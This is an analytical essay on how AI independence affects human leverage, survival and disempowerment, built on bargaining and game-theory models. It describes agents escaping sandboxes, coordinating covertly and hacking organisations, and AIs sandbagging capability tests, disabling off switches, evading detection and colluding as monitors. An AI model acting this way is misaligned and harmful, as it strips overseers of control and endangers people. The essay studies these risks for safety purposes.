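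An AI that doesn't care about people will accept a deal that leaves them more than this share only if

*x<sub>h</sub> < 1 − θ + γ*

Suppose an AI could produce 100 units of its intended output with people's help and 90 without it. Their help is worth 10 units, so the AI would give up at most a tenth of the resources to get it. Now suppose people could also destroy 20 units of output if there were no deal. The AI would then be left with 70, so it would give up as much as three-tenths of the resources to reach a deal.

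The share people need depends on how useful AI makes the resources in their hands. In his calculations, Mohseni measures people's well-being as

*u = 1 − e<sup>−sx</sup>*

where *x* is their share of resources and *s* is how productive AI makes that share. Before AI, people had everything and *s* was 1, which gives a well-being of about 0.63. To get back to that level, people need *sx* to equal 1, so *x<sub>h</sub>* is 1/*s*. If AI makes every field and power station in human hands four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them.

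| Independence (θ) | Cost people can impose (γ) | Most the AI would give up | Enough for people who need more than 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | No, but only just |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.15 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | No |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 | Yes |

Even if people have no way to hurt the AI, its need for them gives them enough hold over it until it can do three-quarters of its work without them. After that they also need a credible threat, and the threat has to grow as the AI needs them less.

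The AI's capability doesn't appear in the formula. An AI a thousand times as capable gains a thousand times as much from human help but also produces a thousand times as much alone, so the fraction it would give up for that help stays the same. A very powerful AI that needed people for half of its output could therefore be a better partner than a much weaker one that needed nobody. Mohseni recommends that researchers track how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires humans, as well as testing what AI can do.

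The formula also implies more protection for people than it first appears to. If AI made their resources twenty times as productive, they would need only a twentieth of the total, and being needed would protect them until θ reached 0.95. But being needed cannot protect them when θ is 1, because an AI that gets nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them loses a little of its output for every field it leaves them.

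The model has one more threshold, *x̄*, the share of resources people need to keep supplying labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, their help stops altogether and the AI's productivity falls to the fraction θ. This threshold can matter more than *x<sub>h</sub>*. If people could live as well as before on a twentieth of the resources but needed a tenth to keep the power stations running, the AI would have to give them a tenth or get no help, and it would stop giving them that share once θ reached 0.9. In reality, help would probably decline gradually as people became poorer.

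Biology has partnerships that are even more unequal, and some have lasted for a very long time. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, descend from free-living bacteria, and their hosts have since taken over most of their genes. But Mohseni points to a microbe called *Monocercomonoides*, which acquired another way to do what its mitochondria did for it and then lost them completely. This proves nothing about machines, since evolution doesn't make decisions as a company or an AI agent might, but it weakens the hope that people could last as long in an economy of machines as mitochondria have in cells.

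### Being needed may not be enough

The formula gives the most an AI would be willing to pay, but the AI may end up paying much less. In the model, the division also depends on what each side would have without an agreement, and on bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience and speed.

In the case where people need a quarter of the resources, suppose a breakdown would cost them half of their old well-being. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it can offer them a little under a tenth of the resources. They will accept because a breakdown would be slightly worse, and they will live about half as well as they did before AI. This can happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them. The deal is peaceful and both sides prefer it to a breakdown, much as a Russian serf might have preferred his lord's terms to the punishment for running away.

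Mohseni ran the model with 16,384 combinations of values to see how often this matters. In about 62 per cent of them, some deal existed that would have benefited both people and an uncaring AI. The deal they reached left people better off than before AI in only 37 per cent, and the AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. As Mohseni says, these percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they are not forecasts.

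People also lose their hold if they compete with one another. Suppose ten towns can each supply all the electricity a data centre needs. They will undercut one another until no town gets more than it would have had without a deal. The data centre needs electricity as much as ever, but it doesn't need any particular town. A supplier has leverage only at a chokepoint, where nobody can undercut it. For example, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and it relies on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. The towns could create a chokepoint too, if they agreed on a price and kept to it.

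Competition between AI systems would help people a little. If several systems wanted the same workers, they would bid up wages, but never above what the workers' help was worth, and that value falls towards zero as the machines learn to manage without people. Copies of one model, or models run by one company, might not bid against each other at all.

Chokepoints revive the worry about owners. Mohseni calculated the outcome if 5 per cent of people controlled the chips and everything needed to make them. Even with a completely uncaring AI, this group stayed better off than before AI until θ reached about 0.92. Everyone else depended on the AI's goodwill by the time it could produce half of its output alone. Much of that gap comes from his assumption that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose. When he gave them the small group's values for both, they needed no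 goodwill at that point. The more solid result is that control over chips gives leverage to whoever holds it, and others benefit only if those few choose to share.

### What an off switch is worth

Mohseni expects the losses that people can impose to matter less as AI improves. Saboteurs who can destroy 20 units of output are a serious threat to an AI that makes 100 but a minor nuisance to one that makes 1,000. In the model, γ falls from 0.2 to 0.02, even though the saboteurs can still destroy the same amount.

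That is convincing about sabotage, but an off switch works differently because it stops all of the AI's output, however large that is. A switch that was certain to work would make γ as large as θ, and people could then insist on whatever they needed. Even an unreliable switch would give people considerable leverage. Suppose an AI weighs a loss by its probability, can do nine-tenths of its work alone, and faces people who need a quarter of the resources. It would leave them their quarter if the chance that they could shut it down was slightly more than one in six. If it didn't need people at all, that chance would have to be better than one in four. Greater capability therefore weakens the threat of a shutdown only if it makes the switch less likely to work.

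However, the AI has to take the threat seriously, and it might not. People might be unwilling to carry it out, because switching off machines that ran the banks and hospitals would hurt them badly too. The AI might also be able to disable the switch beforehand. An AI that no longer needed people would always have a reason to try, since it would do better without them and their switch. Mohseni therefore doesn't count an arrangement that rests on threats alone as mutualism, even if people live well under it.

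### How well operators could stop their agents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested AI companies' control over their own agents, the most serious of them in July. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, a sealed environment for testing unreleased models, and that hundreds of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and shut the agents down. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been working together for months beforehand and leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads".

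In August the company tightened its rules. Under one of them, described in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a process at once if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The next known escape happened a month later, on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

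OpenAI has since built a better switch, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. This central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, and also halts output if the system itself breaks down. With it, the agent in September would have run for less than 20 minutes instead of nearly three hours, provided that the person who acknowledged the alert had also decided to stop it. It wouldn't have helped in the months before July, when nobody knew there was anything to stop. It also covers only OpenAI's own research computers, so it couldn't stop a copy of a model running elsewhere.

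In other cases too, noticing what an agent was doing has been harder than stopping it. In June one of OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but the Australian authorities didn't hear about it until September. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. TechSpot reports that an outside research firm, Transluce, found signs that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a website of the US Education Department. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, and the department found no evidence of any effect on its website or databases. Anthropic has admitted that its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

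LeCun thinks these incidents are no cause for alarm. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable".

He is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented most of them. The September case also fits his view that machines have no drive to dominate, because that agent broke its limits to answer a question. But the case counts against the claim that people stay in charge because they set the goals. OpenAI had set both the task and the restriction, and the agent broke the restriction to pursue the task. If people are safe only because the sandbox is well made, their safety depends on whether engineers can improve sandboxes faster than agents learn to escape them.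 OpenAI had strengthened its sandboxes only a month before the September escape.

People regained control in the July and September cases. They could stop the agents once they found them, because the agents depended on their operator's chips and electricity. In the model's terms, the chance of a successful shutdown was quite low until somebody noticed the problem, and high after that. An agent trying to keep running would therefore do better to avoid detection than to resist shutdown.

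Somebody also has to be willing to use the switch, and a developer loses money and time by stopping its model. CPO Magazine describes a US bill that would deal with this by fining developers up to $20 million a day for not shutting down a rogue model when required to.

### Machines that care about people

If an AI neither needed people nor feared them, they would be as well off as before only if it cared about them. In the model, care means the weight that the AI gives to human well-being compared with its own goal. It runs from 0, for no care at all, to 1, for an AI that wants only what is good for people. Mohseni shows that a fully independent AI has to have a weight of at least

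*κx<sub>h</sub> ÷ (κx<sub>h</sub> + 0.63)*

where *κ* is how much the AI can achieve with all the resources. If people need a quarter of the resources, the required weight is 0.28 when *κ* is 1, but 0.975 when *κ* is 100 and above 0.997 when it is 1,000. A more capable AI gives up more of its own goal with every field it leaves to people, so it has to care more about them to do so. The exact numbers mean little, because they depend on the units in which one measures human well-being and the AI's goal. The climb towards 1 does not depend on the units.

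It does depend on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which are goals that always give an AI a use for more resources, and one that grows faster than people's. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible would have such a goal, but one that wanted to run a single city's trains on time would not. The required weight also stops rising if AI makes people's resources more productive as fast as it improves itself. With *κ* at 100, the weight is 0.975 if people's resources have become four times as productive, but 0.61 if they have become a hundred times as productive. Nobody knows whether the goals of future machines will be insatiable, and the answer determines whether fairly good alignment is enough or whether it has to be nearly perfect.

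Even a machine with modest goals would have to care about people somewhat before it let them correct it, because correction threatens whatever it is trying to do. The better its overseers are at correcting it, the more it stands to lose, so the more it would have to care about people to accept correction.

A caring AI also has to survive competition from less caring ones. Mohseni assumes that there are many variants, and that those which keep more resources spread faster. Suppose caring variants keep 75 per cent of their resources and leave the rest to people, while selfish variants keep everything unless they are caught. If monitors catch 60 per cent of the selfish variants and take half the resources of each one caught, selfish variants keep 70 per cent on average. That is less than caring variants keep, so the selfish ones die out. If monitors catch only 40 per cent, selfish variants keep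 80 per cent on average and take over.

The outcome is more fragile if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, because some of them will be selfish and will let others off. If the detection rate starts at 60 per cent and falls as selfish variants spread, caring variants win only while fewer than about 17 per cent of all variants are selfish. Above that share, the monitoring gets steadily worse. Mohseni therefore recommends that monitors come from outside the population they watch.

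At present people do most of the selecting. A developer who retires a badly behaved machine, or a customer who switches to another one, imposes a penalty in the model's sense, and the process is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. That should favour caring machines as long as people can recognise them. The evidence on whether they can is mixed, since Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users rated conversations with the potential to disempower them higher than average.

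Machines may also have reasons to make themselves hard to judge. Suppose people would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable. A capable AI would then do better by appearing weaker than it is, whether its intentions are good or bad, provided it gives up little by pretending and people rarely see through it. People could then no longer rely on capability tests, and hiding its abilities would not show that an AI was hostile. Mohseni concludes that people should not decide when to halt an AI by its capability alone.

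His model also gives a reason to settle terms early. An AI that people can still stop may promise to treat them well later, but they cannot hold it to that promise once it is stronger. So they may stop it now, even if some deal would have made both sides better off. In one set of calculations, these wasteful halts occurred in 65 per cent of the possible futures when the AI didn't care about people at all. They occurred in 86 per cent when its care had a weight of 0.8, because a kinder AI gave people a better deal at the start and they had more to lose by going on. The halts disappeared only when the weight rose above about 0.995. Binding the AI in advance would prevent the waste, but people would have to design a way to do so while they could still refuse to continue.

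### What the model takes for granted

Mohseni proves what happens if machines come to need people less and people can do less damage to them, but he doesn't prove that either will happen. He assumes that, as AI becomes more capable, its independence and bargaining power grow, the damage people can do to it shrinks in proportion, and a breakdown harms people more.

Growing independence is the easiest of these to believe, but it could take a long time. Machines would have to do all the work people now do to keep data centres running, including mining, building and repairs. An AI that writes excellent software may still be unable to replace an electrical transformer. New jobs that only people can do might also keep appearing, as they have in the past, and he accepts that machines might then never stop depending on people.

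He assumes that if people and the AI fail to agree, the AI would have the use of all the world's resources, minus whatever damage people could do. That assumption deserves more doubt, because AI owns nothing today. Suppose the AI could get hold of only half of the resources. It would produce half as much alone, which has the same effect in the formula as a γ of half θ. With θ at 0.9, γ would be 0.45, and the AI would be willing to leave people up to 55 per cent of the resources, more than twice the quarter that they need. Keeping possession of land, power stations and chips could therefore protect people for a long time after machines had learned to run them, but only if people could defend what they had, which would be hard if they relied on machines to guard it.

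For most of its results, the model also treats humanity as one party, although people are unlikely to act together. A government might side with an AI that promised it victory over a rival, and a company might keep a model running because its customers depended on it. The model also assumes that both parties always know what they stand to lose. Čapek's robots didn't understand how much they needed people, so they killed the only ones who could have helped them survive. People have leverage over a machine only if it recognizes that it would be worse off without them and acts on that.

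## Would machines that do not need people eliminate them?

A machine can have no use for people and still have no reason to kill them. Most people have no use for puffins and never harm one. Sailors and collectors wiped out the great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, because its meat, feathers and eggs were valuable. Not needing people removes one reason to spare them, but their elimination would also require a motive for killing them or a process that kills them without any motive.

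Three such routes come up most often:

- **Competition:** machines take or outbid people for the land, energy and materials that people live on.
- **Conflict:** one side attacks because it expects to be weaker later.
- **Neglect:** the systems that keep people alive break down because nobody maintains them.

### Competition for electricity and land

On a hypothetical island, power stations supply 100,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day. The 1,000 residents each need 20 kWh a day for water, heating and growing food, or a fifth of the supply in total. Each can spend $10 a day on electricity. Data centres then arrive that could use all of the island's power, and the price of each kWh rises to what they can earn with it.

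| Data centres' earnings per kWh | Cost of the 20 kWh a resident needs | What a resident can buy for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $2 | 100 kWh |
| 50 cents | $10 | 20 kWh |
| $1 | $20 | 10 kWh |
| $5 | $100 | 2 kWh |

When the price rises above 50 cents, the residents start to go without electricity, even though the island still produces five times as much as they need. Nobody has attacked them or stolen anything.

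The economist Amartya Sen argued that something similar happened in Bengal in 1943, when a famine killed two to three million people. He thought the food supply had not fallen enough to explain the deaths, and that war spending had driven up the price of rice faster than farm labourers' wages rose. Industrial workers in Calcutta, whose labour the war effort needed, got subsidised rice. Other scholars think the shortage was worse than Sen believed, but rising prices clearly hurt the poorest people.

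The islanders could escape in two ways. If anyone can build a solar farm that produces power for 5 cents, a price of $1 will attract many more of them, and the price will fall again unless suitable sites run out. Residents who owned the right to 20 kWh a day would be safe because they could use it whatever the price. The danger is greatest for people who have to buy necessities out of an income that doesn't rise with the price.

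Land is a tighter limit than energy, at least with present diets and farming methods. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power for all purposes, and more than 8,000 times as much sunlight reaches the Earth. But farms and pastures, mostly for livestock, cover nearly half of the world's habitable land.

### Why the weaker side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) imagine a war between people and AIs that destroys 20 per cent of all resources. Each side has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 per cent, so each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gave each of them more than 40 per cent.

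Peace is harder to keep when power is shifting. Suppose people expect their chance of winning a war to fall from 50 to 10 per cent as the machines improve. A later war would be worth 8 per cent of resources to people and 72 per cent to the machines, so the machines would never concede more than 28 per cent. Fighting now would be worth 40 per cent to people. People who cared mainly about the long run would do better to attack at once because, as in Mohseni's model, they could not rely on a promise of better terms later. With these figures, a lasting deal is possible only if people expect their chance of winning to stay above 25 per cent. Machines that foresaw an attack would also have a reason to strike first.

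An individual AI could also be the declining side. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company has little reason to keep an AI whose goals overlap 40 per cent with its own if it can have one whose goals overlap 80 per cent. An AI that expects its owner to soon delete or reprogram it has little to lose by resisting.

Each side may also misjudge the other. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that such mistakes are especially likely between people and AI, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. If each side in the example believed it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 56 per cent of resources from a war, and no division could give both that much.

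A war of this kind could kill enormous numbers of people. But once a machine had taken away people's weapons and their means of shutting it down, killing them would make it no safer. Fear is therefore most dangerous during the transition, while each side can still hurt the other.

### What happens when nobody maintains the waterworks

Neglect could deprive people of what they need even if no one outbid them for it or wished them harm. Roughly half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. If machines ran the fertiliser plants and the people who buy farmers' food lost their incomes, farmers would order less fertiliser, and the plants would close or switch to making something for other machines. The firms that made their spare parts would close as well. By the time anyone wanted to restart a plant, the parts and the skilled people might both be gone.

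*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) includes a model of how many people would remain able to live without AI. In a normal generation, independent people have slightly fewer children than those who rely on AI. When the AI systems fail, only the independent people have any. Over many generations, the population grows fastest when

*share of independent people = chance of a failure per generation ÷ cost of independence*

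If independence leaves a family with 10 per cent fewer children and the systems fail in 2 per cent of generations, the best share of independent families is 20 per cent. If engineers cut the failure rate to 0.5 per cent, the best share drops to 5 per cent. More reliable machines therefore mean fewer survivors when a failure comes. Real societies can plan ahead and keep more families independent than this, but they may also keep fewer, since a risk of 0.5 per cent per generation is easy to ignore.

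The share in the formula doesn't reach zero while failures remain possible. More generally, neglect could kill billions of people without causing extinction, because a great many survivors could farm by hand. The world supported about 1.6 billion people in 1900, before synthetic fertiliser.

### How much would it cost to spare people?

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares challenges the hope that a powerful AI would ignore people and mine asteroids instead. He argues that a completely indifferent AI could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in the sun. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze.

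Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI through human feedback, guessed in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing everyone would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. (The Earth catches about one two-billionth of the sun's light.) He also guessed that keeping the planet habitable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year.

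An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept those losses. Mohseni found that an AI's care may have to be nearly perfect for people to live as well as before, but keeping them alive takes far fewer resources. An AI that gave human survival no value would devote nothing to it, while one that valued it at a millionth of everything else it could achieve would still gain by devoting a billionth of its resources to it.

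Christiano nevertheless put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent. An AI that already commanded the solar system could spare people using a small share of its resources, but it would have to start on Earth. While it was still limited to Earth, people would occupy a large part of what it could reach and would be most able to interfere.

A machine with a bounded goal, such as keeping a city's trains on time and nothing else, would have little motive to compete for resources. But it might still have a reason to make certain that nobody could ever switch it off.

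### Could trade make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein want to make peace worth more than victory. In their illustration, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A single trade, such as a vaccine in return for computing time, brings each side only 3. But the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the one-time gain of 5,000 from attacking.

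Small deals are also easier to enforce. A court can make a buyer pay for a vaccine, but it couldn't enforce an AI's promise not to destroy humanity, because no one would be alive to sue if the AI broke it. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, but not broad privacy rights or the right to copy or improve themselves.

On the same figures, the incentive could easily disappear. If an AI expects people to have something to sell for only another 1,000 trades, peace is worth 3,000 and a surprise attack 5,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that their peaceful outcome requires a game with no known end. They say that discounting future gains would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, but this is too optimistic, because if each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, all future trades together are worth only 3,000,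 however long they go on. The value could shrink this way because the AI is impatient, or because it needs people a little less each time.

Even when trade is worth more than victory, a side that expects to be attacked does better to attack first. Peace therefore also depends on trust, which Salib and Goldstein hope legal rights would help create. They cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are fair evidence that commerce can restrain violence between groups of people with similar abilities, but they are little evidence of how a partner would act as it gradually stopped needing the other.

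Salib and Goldstein acknowledge limits to their proposal. Like Smith's argument about wages, it can work for an AI that is short of chips but not for one that is short of energy, which people need too. Such an AI would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They also exclude the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to be in that position, since it would have to win with almost no losses and before people could destroy what it wanted. They may be right, which would give people more time, but their proposal offers no protection against an AI that powerful.

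A court would also have to know which AI to punish, and that is difficult when one system can run as thousands of copies. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that people own and AIs run. Each company would hold its own money and computing power, so the AIs in charge would lose resources they wanted if it broke the law.

### Does independence remove the motive for harm?

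Mohseni credits Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, with the argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that much of the danger comes from AIs being at the mercy of whoever controls them. An AI that expects its controllers to shut it down if they discover its real goals has a reason to deceive them or to act first. Legal freedom would remove that reason. His example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it used violence, it might be deactivated and then make no paperclips, but if it could own property, it could buy or manufacture them.

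This is a good argument about fear, but it has two gaps as an argument about independence. A machine that does not need human workers could still have to worry about people switching it off. Even if it had nothing to fear from people, it could still want their land.

Barnett claims only that the vast majority of AIs would have no compelling reason to harm people under well-chosen laws. A commenter on his post replied that an AI with legal rights could still profit from crimes it could hide. Suppose an AI would double its wealth if a pandemic killed its incompetent human business partners, and the authorities would have a 40 per cent chance of tracing the disease to it. If the AI would lose everything when caught, releasing the disease would still raise its expected wealth by 20 per cent. The expected gain disappears only when the chance of detection reaches 50 per cent.

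If Barnett is right about the vast majority of AIs, theft might stay at a tolerable level, but a single exception could still start a pandemic that kills millions.

### When the owners decide

If machines stay obedient, their owners decide what happens to everyone else. The American writer Peter Frase called the worst outcome "exterminism" in *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay that he expanded into a book in 2016. He took the word from the historian E. P. Thompson, who had used it in writing about the nuclear arms race. Frase assumes that machines do nearly all the work, then asks whether resources are plentiful and whether people are equal.

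| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| **Plenty** | Communism | Rentism: owners charge everyone else for access |
| **Scarcity** | Socialism | Exterminism |

In exterminism, one of Frase's four futures, the rich no longer need the poor as workers, and there aren't enough resources for everyone to live as the rich do. The poor are then only a danger to the rich, who retreat into guarded enclaves. Some of the rich may eventually decide to end the danger by killing the poor. Frase saw early signs of this in gated communities, mass imprisonment and military drones. He offered the four futures as thought experiments rather than forecasts.

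In Frase's scheme, elimination requires scarcity as well as hierarchy, though people often leave out scarcity when they retell it. If machines made output many times larger, owners could support everyone with a small part of their income. They would have less to gain from killing people unless something that machines could not multiply, such as land, was running short. Gated communities show that rich people will pay to keep others out, but this does not show that they would kill them. However, owners with obedient machines would not need to persuade soldiers, so a few ruthless people could do what would once have required thousands.

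### What has happened to people whom the powerful did not need

Every past society needed people to work, but many groups have lost their value to the people in power. Around 1800, landlords in the Scottish Highlands made large profits from tenants who burned seaweed to produce kelp, an ash used in making soap and glass. They supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After the kelp trade collapsed in the 1820s, many landlords evicted tenants and paid for their passage to Canada or Australia. When the potato crop failed in 1846, charities, the government and some landlords fed those who remained, and comparatively few starved.

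In Ireland, the failure of the same crop led to about a million deaths in a population of about 8.5 million. Ireland went on exporting food. A law of 1847 refused public relief to anyone who occupied more than a quarter of an acre, so many families had to give up their land to get food, which suited landlords who wanted to clear their estates.

German officials went much further in 1941. Before invading the Soviet Union, they planned to seize its food and wrote that tens of millions of people there would become superfluous and would die or have to move to Siberia. Germany never had enough control to carry out the whole plan, but about two million captured Soviet soldiers died within eight months, mostly from hunger, cold and disease. The death rate fell after German leaders decided they wanted the prisoners' labour, although a great many more died. Being useful did not guarantee survival,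 since the same government murdered Jewish workers whom its arms factories wanted to keep.

Ancient Rome supported people it could have managed without. Under the emperor Augustus, about 200,000 male citizens received free grain whether or not they worked, partly because a hungry crowd in the capital could riot. Slaves and foreigners had no right to it.

These few cases fit Wright's comparison of settlers who needed indigenous labour with settlers who didn't. They also suggest that people who lost their usefulness were in most danger when somebody wanted their land or food, and when they had neither a recognised claim to help nor the means to cause trouble. The Highlanders also had somewhere to go, which might not be true of people whom machines displaced everywhere at once.

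*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful. It argues that groups with conflicting goals have often avoided catastrophe, and that people and AGI should too. Those groups did often avoid it, but most of them needed each other or could hurt each other, so their history is a poor guide to a case in which one side is no longer needed and can no longer hurt the other.

### Extinction and permanent disempowerment need different evidence

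*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) is a failure-mode analysis, which identifies what would have to go wrong at each stage and which safeguards would have to fail. It distinguishes three outcomes that people often confuse.

| Outcome | What an argument for it has to show |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Something kills every human being, despite dispersed populations and all attempts to intervene or adapt |
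| Irreversible collapse | Survivors can never restore enough of civilisation for a viable future |
| Permanent disempowerment | People lose meaningful influence over the future and have no realistic way to regain it |

Human extinction is much harder to cause than a disaster that kills billions. Neglect would be unlikely to cause it, because it would not harm people who can look after themselves. Competition could cause it if machines took or ruined nearly all habitable land, or blocked the sun. War could cause it through a weapon that spread by itself, such as an engineered disease, or if the winner hunted down survivors who no longer threatened it.

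An AI that killed everyone would then have to keep itself running. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra says it seems AIs would have to be self-sufficient to cause full human extinction, and that she considers self-sufficient AI "more likely than not within 10 years". An attacker might misjudge whether it is self-sufficient, as Čapek's robots did. Cotra also asks how many people a given population of AIs would need to sustain it. If the AIs needed only a few thousand technicians, their dependence would give them a reason to spare those technicians but nobody else.

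People can be permanently disempowered without a disaster or killing, but it is hard to prove that a loss of power is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation to machines is not permanent disempowerment if people can still replace the machines or change the rules, and that a failure to recover power by some date doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

They divide the total risk into two parts:

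*total risk = chance of a catastrophe × chance that it leads to a permanent outcome + chance of a permanent outcome without a catastrophe*

They give no estimates, but made-up numbers show why the second part matters. If a catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of happening and, if it happens, a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent, it adds 0.5 percentage points to the total risk. A 5 per cent chance of gradual, permanent disempowerment would then account for about nine-tenths of that total, and in those cases people would still be alive.

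How bad disempowerment would be depends on what happens to people afterwards. In a comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett complained that the word "disempowerment" can describe a world where people receive less than 1 per cent of all income but have a high standard of living. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks people probably would not survive long after losing control.

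Their disagreement is partly about how stable such an arrangement would be. If whoever was in charge had a 1 per cent chance each year of withdrawing what people need to live, people would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. At 0.1 per cent a year, they would have about a 90 per cent chance. Disempowered people could do little to lower that risk, so their survival would depend on arrangements made before they lost power.

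## Does competition make the outcome inevitable?

If people's safety depends on arrangements they make while they still have power, they have good reason to make them now. A common reply is that whoever goes first will lose out to competitors. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose business to a faster company that doesn't, and a cautious country will fall behind a reckless one. Kulveit and colleagues write that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

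The argument applies even to people who are not greedy or careless and who see the danger clearly. But it holds only if machines that decide alone perform better than machines under human supervision, and if poor performers go out of business. Both conditions may hold for a trading firm, but a court or a tax office has no competitors. The argument also bears mainly on why people might hand over control against their own wishes, and much less on whether they would survive afterwards.

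### Two firms and a regulator

Suppose two trading firms employ staff who approve every trade their software proposes. Approval takes time, so a firm that drops it can beat its rival to the best trades. But unchecked software sometimes causes a crash that hurts both firms. Their yearly profits, in millions, might look like this:

| | B keeps its staff in charge | B lets the software decide |
|---|---|---|
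| **A keeps its staff in charge** | 10 each | A gets 2, B gets 15 |
| **A lets the software decide** | A gets 15, B gets 2 | 5 each |

Whatever B does, A earns more by letting the software decide (15 instead of 10, or 5 instead of 2). The same is true of B. Both therefore drop human approval and earn 5 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between people and AIs.

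A regulator can change the result with a fine. If the fine for trading without human approval is 6, a firm whose competitor obeys the rule earns 9 by breaking it and 10 by obeying. A firm whose competitor breaks the rule loses 1 by breaking it too and earns 2 by obeying. Both firms now do better to keep their staff. If the regulator catches only half of the offenders, the fine has to be above 10.

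The firms might also manage without a regulator if they expect to compete for years, with each keeping its staff for as long as the other does. A firm that broke this arrangement would gain 5 once and lose 5 in every later year, so keeping staff is worthwhile if there is at least an even chance each year that the competition will continue. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, and if one year's advantage isn't enough to drive the rival out of business.

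Customers can create some of the same pressure for safety as regulators. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to its bankruptcy. But customers can create this pressure only where failures are as obvious as a plane crash.

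### Two states with nobody above them

No regulator can fine a great power. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine two states that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically useful thinking. Each state either races or pauses to make its AI safe. A state that pauses can still win, but racing improves its chances. A state's expected payoff is

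*chance of winning × [s − (1 − s)C] + chance of losing × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]*

Here *s* is the chance that the state keeps its AI under control if it wins, and *r* is the same chance for its rival. Each is 1 if that state pauses and 0.85 if it races. *C* is the harm from losing control, which falls on both states, and *W* is the winner's advantage. A state gets 1 from a safe victory and 1 − *W* from a safe defeat.

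The next table applies their formula to two equally advanced states, assuming that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and that racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
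| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When losing control is only as bad as a safe victory is good, the states are in the same trap as the trading firms. When losing control is three times as bad, each state prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so each needs only to be confident that the other will pause. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the real race is such a trust dilemma, and that cooperation is therefore achievable. When losing control is ten times as bad, each state does better to pause whatever the other does.

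With these numbers, a mutual pause can last if the harm from losing control is above about 1.6. If the loser receives three-tenths of the value of winning, the threshold falls to 0.8. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI could therefore make restraint easier, even if nobody became more afraid of the technology.

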